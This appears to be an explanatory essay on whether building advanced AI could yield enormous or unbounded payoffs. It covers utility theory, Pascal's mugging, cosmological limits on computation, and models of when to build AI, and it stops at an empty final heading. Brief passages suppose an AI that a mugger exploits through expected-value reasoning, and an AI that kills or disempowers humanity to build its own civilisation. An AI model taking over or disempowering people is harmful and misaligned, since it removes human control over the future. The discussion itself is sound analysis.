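# Could creating advanced AI yield very large or unbounded payoffs?

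## What would a very large, unbounded or infinite payoff be?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. One of its oldest disputes is about how large payoffs can be. If there is no limit to how good a payoff can be, a tiny chance of a large enough one can outweigh anything certain, which many people find absurd. Others reply that this does no harm because nobody ever faces such payoffs. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, makes the dispute practical because some people who expect such systems also expect them to make possible a future vastly larger or richer than the present.

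### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility equals the number of lives saved, the sure option has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore gambles, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

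One reader of that essay felt drawn to saving one person for certain, and attributed this to doubt about the odds. In a real emergency, a chance that looks like 1% may not really be 1%, while near-certainty about saving one person is probably well founded. When the reader imagined a slower case where the chance was definitely 1%, the gamble seemed clearly better.

Another agent might accept the odds and still refuse because of how it values the outcomes. Suppose saving n lives has utility n/(n + 50), which rises with every life but never reaches 1. Saving one life is then worth about 0.0196. Saving a thousand is worth about 0.952, so a 1% chance of doing so is worth about 0.0095, and the agent chooses to save one life for certain. It would make the same choice however many lives the gamble offered, because a 1% chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than 0.01. This utility function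 is bounded, meaning it has a finite ceiling and floor that no outcome can pass. With an unbounded utility function, for any number you name, some possible outcome is worth more.

An agent whose utility has a ceiling may still gamble. With 1,000 in place of 50 in the formula, the sure life is worth about 0.001 and the gamble about 0.005, so the agent gambles again. Where the curve flattens matters as much as whether it has a ceiling. The amount of a good is also distinct from its utility. We may be able to use physics and economics to estimate how many lives a future could contain, but how much better a million lives are than a thousand depends only on the agent's values. Utility also has no natural unit, since multiplying every utility by 1,000 changes no choice, so a payoff can be large only in comparison with something else.

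### Four kinds of enormous payoff

People use phrases like "infinite stakes" for several different things.

| Kind of payoff | Example | Possible under a bounded utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| A huge finite payoff | A future with 10^40 happy lives | Yes, but its utility stays below the ceiling |
| A range of payoffs with no ceiling | One happy day, two, four, eight and so on, each twice as good as the one before | No |
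| One infinitely valuable outcome | Eternity in Heaven, as Blaise Pascal saw it | No |
| An infinite expectation built from finite outcomes | The St Petersburg gamble, with prizes in utility | No |

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* defines the absence of a ceiling without using numbers. An agent has unbounded utilities if there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each worse than a coin toss between some fixed baseline outcome and the next outcome in the sequence. Roughly, each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before it. None of them is infinitely good, just as no whole number is infinite even though there is no largest one.

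An infinitely valuable outcome does not fit standard expected utility theory. One of the axioms in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of the theory, continuity, is that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which A is $1, B is $2 and C is a prize of infinite utility. Any gamble with even the slightest chance of C is better than B. Without that chance, only A is left, which is worse than B. So no gamble is exactly as good as B, and the axiom fails.

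The encyclopedia concludes that utility must therefore be bounded, which goes too far. The argument excludes infinite value, but a rule that gives n happy days a utility of n never assigns an infinite number and still has no ceiling. *Utility need not be bounded*, a defence of functions without a ceiling, comes with a useful counterexample in its discussion: the axioms of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker require every prospect to have finite utility, yet they let utility run without limit in both directions. (Leonard Savage's axioms do imply a ceiling, by a proof about gambles with endlessly many outcomes.)

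The St Petersburg gamble shows how an infinite expectation can arise without any infinite prize. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, with dice, and Gabriel Cramer gave it its coin in 1728. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes k flips, which has probability 2^−k, the player wins 2^k dollars. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

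which grows past every finite number. Yet the player always wins a finite sum, and three times in four it is $4 or less. Russell and Isaacs, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, point out that whatever the gamble is worth, "no particular outcome could be worth exactly that much". It is better than any prize it can pay, but a sure outcome of infinite value would be better still.

Cramer suggested two solutions. The first was that beyond ten or twenty million coins, more money brings no more pleasure. If winnings are capped at 2^24 dollars, about 16.8 million, the gamble is worth $25, with a dollar coming from each of the first 24 possible flips and one more from all the longer runs together. The second was that the value of money grows with its square root, so each extra coin adds less value but always adds some. This makes the expected utility about 2.4, the same as the utility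 of about $6 in hand. But as Karl Menger noted in 1934, larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again. If the gamble pays 4^k dollars instead of 2^k, the square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum is infinite. Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to keep expected utility finite for every gamble. If every outcome has a utility of at most M, however, no gamble can have an expected utility above M, whatever its prizes.

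### Pascal's mugging

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large powers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the number in the threat has one more arrow. An idealised reasoner using Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description, the number of victims grows far faster than the probability shrinks, and multiplying the two still gives something close to 3↑↑↑↑3. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, worried that an AI strictly following the calculation would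 let minute differences between such probabilities override everything else, including the fate of the Earth. He had no satisfactory answer and asked readers for one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers that are easy to check. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, and Pascal hands it over. The story differs from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in Heaven justifies religious belief, because the mugger says his powers are strictly finite. Pascal therefore can't escape the problem by doubting infinity. Because his utility function is unbounded, the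 mugger can respond to any finite odds by raising the offer. If the function were bounded, the mugger could not raise the offer's value to Pascal beyond a fixed limit.

### Is anyone ever offered such a gamble?

Critics of unbounded utility think cases like these settle the matter. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because the St Petersburg paradox arises otherwise. Defenders have mostly answered that the gambles are unrealistic. Jeffrey wrote that anyone offering the St Petersburg gamble is lying, since the offer means "pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". A bank with 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, can offer only a game worth $41. *Utility need not be bounded* makes the same objection and adds that the bank would lose an infinite amount on average. Even *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which favours bounded utility, concedes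 that one proof for it relies on an infinite series of bets that nobody has time to make. A commenter on MichaelStJules's *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* (2022) complains that Savage's axioms demand preferences over every mathematically possible link between actions and results, including ones unrelated to the real world.

There is a quick reply to this, which I would not rest much on by itself.

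The philosophers Hájek and Smithson observe that the paradox is contagious. If you give any nonzero probability to the bank being able to pay, your own expectation is infinite too, because any nonzero fraction of infinity is infinite. A critic makes the same point in the discussion of *Utility need not be bounded*, where neither the critic nor the author persuades the other. The author replies that "yes, but what if?" works against any theory, including logic, and that a theory of utility may leave such games outside its scope.

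A better reply is that a gamble doesn't need a banker. Any action with uncertain results is a gamble, and its outcome can be worth more than any casino could pay. The game theorist Robert Aumann similarly suggested in 1977 that the prize might be an open-ended activity such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or "engaging in research with possibly spectacular results". Building a powerful AI fits that last description well. If it goes right, the prize might include much of what a civilisation could ever do with the resources within its reach. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* similarly replaces talk about magic with real-world possibilities, asking a modern Pascal how long the Earth can sustain human life and then handing over printed excerpts from Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead.

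So the defenders' answer depends on whether building AI really is a gamble with an enormous prize and a roughly one-in-ten chance of winning, rather than one in 10 quadrillion. If it is, bounded and unbounded utility functions can imply opposite choices in a decision people actually face. A huge finite payoff is enough to create this conflict, but the harder paradoxes require unbounded or infinite payoffs. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, link unbounded payoffs with the St Petersburg gamble and infinite payoffs with Pascal's wager. An argument that AI could make the future very large is not enough to show that it could make the future infinitely valuable.

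### What designers have to decide

Whether designers build an AI, and what risk they accept in doing so, depends partly on their own values. Suppose the future without AI is certain to be worth 1 unit, while building AI brings a 10% chance of a future with a million times as much of everything good and a 90% chance of extinction, worth 0. If the designers' utility is proportional to those goods, building has an expected utility of 100,000, compared with 1 for not building, so they build. If their utility is bounded, and they think the future without AI already reaches a fifth of the maximum, building offers at most 10% of the maximum in expectation, compared with 20% for not building, so they refuse.

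They must also choose what utility function, if any, to give the AI. Yudkowsky's worry about the mugger is about this choice. The two answers can differ. Designers who count every additional life equally might still give their AI a bounded function because they do not trust its estimates of tiny probabilities. The AI would then turn down some long shots that the designers themselves would take.

One objection is that such payoffs are implausible. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, the value our decisions can create is finite. The speed of light restricts economic growth, and the physics of information sets a much higher but still finite limit on value in a broader sense. Even if an agent's utility function were unbounded, the best outcome it could reach would be finite. But that limit may be astronomically high, and an agent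 with an unbounded utility function will want to know how likely it is that the physics is wrong.

The other objection is that nobody can measure payoffs of this size. Suppose an agent prefers C to B and B to A. Decision theorists measure the utility of B relative to the other two by finding the chance of getting C, with A otherwise, at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and B. If C is 10^20 times as far above A as B is, that chance is one in 10^20. Hardly anyone could say whether they would be indifferent at one in 10^20 or at one in 10^25, but the value of C differs by a factor of 100,000 between the two.

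## How much value could known physics allow?

Physics limits how many stars a civilisation could reach, how much energy it could draw from them, and how many minds that energy could run. The value assigned to each mind, or to each unit of output, is a separate and much less certain assumption.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives humanity forgoes for every century in which it has not settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took the supercluster to hold about 10^13 stars. He borrowed Robert Bradbury's estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and he put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second or fewer. The number of minds that could run at once is then

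10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per star ÷ 10^17 operations per mind = 10^38 minds

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom also estimates that, without digital people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 biological humans if 10^10 could live around an average star.

Digital minds outnumber biological people here by a factor of 10^15, mainly because they use far more of their star's light. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, recounts that Bradbury got his figure of 10^42 operations per second by dividing 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, by 10^−16 joules per operation. At that efficiency, a mind that needs 10^17 operations per second runs on 10 watts, around half of what a human brain uses. Bradbury's computer captures a large part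 of its star's light, whereas a planet like the Earth intercepts less than a billionth, and very little of that powers brains.

Whether Bradbury's figure of 10^−16 joules per operation is realistic depends on what counts as an operation. By Gurses's numbers, the supercomputer El Capitan uses about 1.6 × 10^−11 joules for each floating-point operation (one step of arithmetic on long numbers), about 160,000 times Bradbury's figure. But a single logic gate in a 2023 chip uses 6.5 × 10^−16 joules per switch, only 6.5 times his figure. The estimate for the brain has to use the same kind of operation for the division to be meaningful.

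Known physics also leaves room for a higher figure than Bradbury's. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Gurses cites a later calculation by Jason Wright that a structure capturing all of a star's light and computing at this limit could perform about 10^47 operations a second. That would multiply Bostrom's digital total by 100,000.

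Estimating value from the number of minds requires assumptions beyond physics. Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy too, and that a good counts the same whenever it occurs. He points out that the last two can be weakened. For example, if diversity is part of what matters, each additional person may add less of it, but the total value stays enormous as long as a significant part of value still adds up across people.

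The digital figure also depends on how much welfare a given amount of computation produces. If a mind takes 10^22 operations a second instead of 10^17, the supercluster holds 10^33 minds. If simulated people feel nothing, they may add no value, which would leave only the 10^23 biological people.

### Why the larger figure depends on AI

*Astronomical Waste* attributes the computers to advanced molecular nanotechnology and does not argue that AI is necessary. The case for AI comes from the larger figure, because the 10^38 minds it counts are software. Some might be copies of human brains, which not everyone would call AI, but making them would still require machines that can do what a human mind does.

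A civilisation would also have to reach other stars to use their resources. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that a craft travelling between groups of galaxies must survive for millions of years, then slow down and found a new outpost, which would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, rely on self-replicating machines, which build copies of themselves from local materials. They argue that with these machines there is essentially no limit to how much of the solid matter in solar systems a civilisation could use.

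A machine ten million light years from home would wait at least twenty million years for a reply to any request for help. It would have to find materials, repair itself and build things nobody has designed for that place. This looks very much like a job for advanced AI. But that doesn't show that humanity needs such AI soon, or that AI should get credit for all the value, since people might reach the same point more slowly.

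### How much of the universe is within reach

Bostrom chose one supercluster because it was big enough to make his point, but the region we could in principle affect is far larger. That region is still limited, because space is expanding and, in the standard cosmological model, the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach some galaxies, because the distance ahead of it stretches faster and faster. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe, which includes everything that an action taken here and now could ever influence.

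The edge of the region we could ever reach lies 16.5 billion light years away at today's distances, and Ord estimates that the region contains about 20 billion galaxies with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. That is less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Sandberg and Manheim put the edge at 14.5 billion light years, which would cut the region's volume by about a third.

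Applying Bostrom's figures for each star to larger and smaller regions gives:

| Region | Stars | Biological people at one time | Digital minds at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^21 | 10^36 |
| Virgo Supercluster | 10^13 | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Affectable universe | 10^21 to 10^23 | 10^31 to 10^33 | 10^46 to 10^48 |

Bostrom has since estimated that humanity could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, enough for a total of around 10^35 biological people or 10^58 digital minds. These totals are larger because they count lives over a very long period.

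The last row of the table assumes travel at nearly the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation travelling at a tenth of that speed can reach only a thousandth as much matter. Delay reduces the reachable matter much less. The affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion, so losing 1% would take 50 million years. Bostrom, reasoning from the lifespan of galaxies, similarly concluded that lowering the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On these numbers, the size of the potential payoff is no reason to hurry if waiting makes success even slightly more likely.

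Counting stars may also understate the available resources. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lives, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But Ord warns that 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which we hardly know how to interact with, or thin gas between galaxies that may be impossible to gather.

### The limit on computation

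A civilisation could get more computation from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool, because Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, when one joule would allow 10^30 times as many erasures as it does today. The surroundings get no colder after that, because the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation at that temperature. Each erasure therefore always takes at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of them.

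In 2004 the physicists Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on computation in *Universal Limits on Computation*. They imagined a civilisation that sends self-replicating machines in every direction at close to the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the energy home.

In a universe that expands exponentially at a rate H, the horizon lies at a distance of c/H, where c is the speed of light. That is about 14 billion light years. If a machine goes more than halfway there, nothing it sends back will ever arrive. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the matter is useless to the people at home. Expansion also stretches the returning radiation and weakens it, which Krauss and Starkman count as another factor of eight. That leaves 1/64 of the energy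 in the matter now inside the horizon:

E = Ω c^5 / (128 G H) ≈ 3.5 × 10^67 joules

Here G is the gravitational constant and Ω is matter's share of the universe's energy density, about 0.3. At the horizon's temperature, erasing one bit takes about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Dividing the energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits, the most that anyone at the centre could ever process.

Krauss and Starkman also considered having each machine compute on the spot and send home only its answers. This avoids the losses on the journey, but each machine has limited time before it drops out of contact, and the total is about a sixth as large. They add that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, that would be 400 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^120.

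The bound covers only results that come back to one place. Someone who values happy lives wherever they occur doesn't need anything sent back. Ord suggests that a civilisation seeking the most computation in total should spread out and let each cluster of galaxies use its own resources. If all the matter in the affectable universe became energy for computing, at the same energy per bit, the total would be roughly 10^122, a hundred times the bound.

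Reversible computation, which can always run backwards, might also exceed the bound. Landauer's minimum applies to operations that erase information, so in principle reversible computation has no such minimum. But Sandberg and colleagues argue that even a reversible computer must erase bits to correct its errors, so it too eventually runs out of energy. The total stays finite, though it could be well above 10^120.

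At Bostrom's rate, a century of human thought takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. If each operation erases one bit, 1.35 × 10^120 bits would be enough for about 4 × 10^93 lives. I would treat that only as an upper limit. It assumes hardware that works at 10^−30 kelvin, which Ord thinks may be impossible. Ord also mentions that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting is useful. Krauss and Starkman say that nobody yet understands how consciousness relates to the complexity of a computation.

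The ceiling also depends on almost perfect patience. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years equals growth of about five parts in 100 billion a year, so anyone who discounts future welfare at a higher constant rate would rather use the energy now. Sandberg and colleagues think an advanced civilisation would have little reason to discount, since it could expect to survive and might simply pause its minds until it was time to use the energy.

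### Why growth has to slow down

Economists usually measure output in money, and a growing economy does not need more matter for every extra dollar. Sandberg and Manheim test whether this lets growth escape these limits. They consider the next 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, in which a civilisation can use at most about one galaxy. At 2% growth a year, its economy would have to become 1.02^100,000 times larger, or about 10^860.

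Sandberg and Manheim compare this with an absurdly productive galaxy. Its mass of 3 × 10^42 kilograms would make 4 × 10^40 people weighing 70 kilograms each, with no mass left for anything else. If each produced $1 million a year from the first day, together they would produce $4 × 10^51 in 100,000 years. Sandberg and Manheim take the present value of all human production, which they put at $50 quadrillion, as the most that humanity could invest today. The return on that investment would be about 0.08% a year.

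The inputs have problems, but these hardly affect the result, because an annual return over 100,000 years is very insensitive to the final total. World output of $100 trillion a year, discounted at 2%, is worth $5 quadrillion, a tenth of the figure used. Correcting this raises the return only to 0.083%. About 93.5% of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to turn into people, and leaving it out lowers the return by about 0.003 percentage points. Even if each person produced a googol dollars a year (10^100), the return would be 0.3%.

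For 2% growth to continue, each of those people would eventually have to produce more than 10^833 dollars' worth a year. This wouldn't violate any law of physics, since a price is only a number, but it is implausible because it would make one person's yearly output worth vastly more than everything humanity has ever made. So the economic limit depends on a judgment that value per person, or per kilogram, can't rise that far. I find that judgment easy to accept, but it doesn't follow from the speed of light.

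What the speed of light does supply is a limit on materials. After t years, a civilisation expanding at light speed c has reached a sphere with a radius of ct. If matter has an average density ρ, the most it can have collected is

(4π/3) ρ c³ t³

The reachable volume grows with the cube of time, so it would grow eightfold between year 100,000 and year 200,000. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, so over the same period it would grow by another factor of 10^860. Over longer periods, the reachable volume grows more slowly than the cube of time, because cosmic expansion puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

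Exponential growth in energy use would soon run into physical limits. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when energy demand, growing from today's level, would equal the Sun's whole output. Their formula gives about 1,000 years at 3% annual growth and 200 years at 15%, a rate they think AI could bring about for electricity. Further growth would require energy from other stars. If energy use grows at a rate r, the radius of the settled region has to grow at r/3, so its edge reaches light speed at a radius of 3c/r. That radius is 100 light years at 3% growth and 20 at 15%.

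Doing more with each joule would only delay the end of exponential growth. Going from Bradbury's 10^−16 joules per operation to Landauer's minimum at the present temperature of the cosmic microwave background would allow about four million times as many operations per joule. Growth of 2% a year would use up that gain in under 800 years. After that, the economy could keep growing exponentially only if people valued each operation more and more, without limit.

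### What new evidence about dark energy changes

The edge of the affectable universe and the bound on computation both rest on the assumption that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. The standard cosmological model attributes this acceleration to dark energy, whose nature is unknown, and treats its density as constant. Physicists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density is constant, w is −1. Ord explains that values between −1 and −1/3 lead to roughly the same outcome, in which only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If w fell below −1 and stayed there, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving less time to use them.

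Measurements in the past two years have cast doubt on whether dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies. Its data alone favour a changing dark energy at 2σ, and at around 3σ when combined with supernovae and the background radiation, according to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025). *Beyond j=1* (2026) puts the preference at roughly 3 to 4σ, while physicists usually want 5σ before they announce a discovery. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard model either. But a result from this year moved part of the evidence back towards a constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). For now, the expansion is still accelerating, according to Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion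 of the universe* (2026).

The universe could eventually stop expanding and collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits a model in which a field rolls toward the minimum of its potential energy, and finds a 93.8% probability that this minimum is below zero, which would lead to a collapse. That probability holds only within the model and its starting assumptions, and the best fit has a minimum above zero. With the first year of DESI data, Gialamas and colleagues also found that most of the preference for changing dark energy disappeared when they left out 194 nearby supernovae. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a "remote possibility", which seems about right.

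A collapse would lower the upper limit, since nobody could wait a trillion years for the universe to cool if it ended first. It would matter much less for Bostrom's figure of 10^38 minds, which depends only on nearby stars that are still burning. If the acceleration instead stopped for good without a collapse, the limit on how many galaxies we could reach would disappear, and the simplest argument that the total is finite would no longer hold.

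As long as the standard model holds, that argument is strong. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information, so it has only finitely many distinguishable states. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a limit of 8.3 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe. If each state has a finite utility, the highest achievable utility is also finite. But even with a finite limit, a tiny chance of a very large payoff can have enormous expected value. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, the odds Pascal gave his mugger, of filling the Virgo Supercluster with 10^38 happy minds has an expected value of 10^22 happy minds.

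## How much of that value would building AI add?

Building AI adds only the difference in value between the future it leads to and the future people would otherwise get. A developer can't count all 10^38 minds as the payoff of its own decision if humanity would have filled the Virgo Supercluster anyway, either with AI that someone else built or more slowly without AI.

### Now, later or never

Suppose some designers use their own utility function to compare building AI now, building it later and never building it. They put extinction at 0 and a flourishing future at V. If they build now, they succeed with probability p and otherwise everyone dies. If they wait, humanity survives the wait with probability s, they then succeed with probability p′, and the delay costs a fraction d of V. If nobody ever builds AI, humanity still reaches a flourishing future with probability q, and otherwise has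 a modest one worth M. The expected utilities are

EU(now) = pV

EU(later) = s p′ (1 − d) V

EU(never) = qV + (1 − q)M

The payoff of building now is EU(now) minus the expected utility of the best alternative.

In an example with invented numbers, a flourishing future is worth 1,000 and a modest one 10. Building now succeeds 80% of the time. Waiting 30 years raises that to 90% but brings a 2% chance that some other catastrophe strikes first, and the delay itself loses almost no value. Without AI, humanity has a 30% chance of flourishing. The expected utility is then 800 for building now, 882 for building later and 307 for never building, so building now is 493 better than never building but 82 worse than waiting. Designers who considered only "now or never" would wrongly choose to build now. Even if the flourishing future were worth a million times more, waiting would still have the higher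 expected utility.

### Delay against extinction risk

Bostrom would accept millions of years of delay in building AI for a small cut in extinction risk, despite the lives lost with every second of delay. Delay and extinction risk each reduce the expected value by a fraction of the same V, so the size of V doesn't affect the comparison. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the total, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses one part in 100. A ten-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

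This assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years loses about 1% of the future's expected value, a million times more than the lost starlight. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of building AI too early. In the model, the best time to build is when the annual percentage growth in the chance of success equals the annual background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1%. If the chance of success is 80% and rising by one percentage point a year, it is growing by 1.25%, so waiting is better. Once the chance is 95% and rising by only a tenth of a point a year, growth is down to about 0.1%, and it is about time to build. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble with a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

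Speed matters much more to someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes that view and assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, or 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine stops ageing. Building it raises life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own recommendation is to move quickly to the capability and then, in many cases, pause briefly before deploying it fully.

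The 97% figure is based on counting extinction only as the loss of people now alive, and on treating a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Many would reject the second assumption. The case for haste rests on the 170,000 people who die every day, not on the value of a vast future. If future generations are given full weight, the earlier comparison applies, and even tiny reductions in risk justify long delays.

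### If someone else would build it

Suppose a rival would build the same AI two years later with the same chance of success. The first developer then adds only two years to a billion-year future. That is still about 10^36 lives on Bostrom's figures, but it is tiny compared with any effect the developer has on the odds of success. If the developer has an 80% chance of success and the rival 79%, being first adds one percent of V. Being first does harm if the rival is more careful, as does joining the race if that makes everyone else less careful.

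Other species could also replace us. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that our part of the universe stayed empty after humans died out. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if nothing could replace us, assuming the replacements would be as good as we are.

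An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably also build a civilisation. Its takeover would be a vast loss only if that civilisation were much worse than ours, so assigning failure a value of zero in the example above is a value judgment.

### If catastrophe keeps threatening

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think extinction risk is very high should expect less from reducing it. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r)^n, so the expected value of the future is

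v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, the figure is 999. If we count the present century as already secure, the expected total is 1/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. That gives five centuries at 20% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk, r, by a fraction f but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected afterwards. The gain is the product, fv, which does not depend on r. Eliminating every extinction risk for the next hundred years would therefore be worth one century of ordinary human life, however dangerous the world is.

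Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows in proportion to time, cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If it grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. The matter a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of time, at least early on, and repeating his calculation with cubic growth gives about 60 times. None of these values is astronomical, but if the risk is only 0.02% per century, the same relative cut under quadratic growth is worth 5 million times as much as the present century.

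The argument limits how long the future lasts, but a short future could still hold enormous value if AI made it rich quickly. On the figures Bostrom used, computers around the Sun alone could run 10^25 minds, about 10^15 times the present population. A civilisation that built them within a century and lasted a few centuries more would contain vastly more life than all of history so far.

A high recurring risk all but rules out payoffs that take a long time to collect. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of lasting the 100,000 years needed to cross the Milky Way is about 10^−97, compared with 37% if the risk is 0.1% per century.

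### If the effect fades

The effect of a particular decision can disappear even if civilisation survives. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that a decision makes a lasting difference only if the state it brings about persists and the state it prevented would also have persisted. Banning a weapon adds little if a later government would lift the ban, or if another government would have imposed it anyway.

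Tarsney models this with "nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. A war might destroy the civilisation somebody saved, or a new species might fill the gap that extinction would have left. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the chance that an effect survives for t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the effort is

p × ∫ (value at stake in year t) × e^(−rt) dt

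where p is the change it makes in the probability of a good outcome.

His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^−14, a deliberately low figure. The example assumes that after those thousand years, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around each. The table gives the value of the work on extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

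| Nullifying events per year | If people settle other stars | If they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 |

With settlement, the two options break even at about 1.35 events per 10,000 years. Events are ten times rarer in the fourth row than in the third, which makes the payoff 10,000 times larger because settled territory grows with the cube of time and the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴.

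A decision about building AI could change the odds by far more than 2 × 10^−14. If it changed them by one percentage point, and nullifying events occurred once per thousand years, Tarsney's model would give a payoff of about 1.7 × 10^12 years of healthy life. That is nearly 300 times what he assumes humanity now enjoys each year. With one event per 100 million years, the payoff would be about 10^15 times larger. The first payoff is large in the way that preventing a world war would be, but only the second is astronomical.

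Nobody knows which rate is right, and averaging over the possibilities favours the largest payoffs. Tarsney assigns a probability of one in a thousand to interstellar settlement and, if it happens, one in a thousand to a rate of one event per million years or lower. Even with these odds, the $1 million spent on extinction risk does at least 47 times as much expected good as the health programmes.

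### Could AI make its own effects last?

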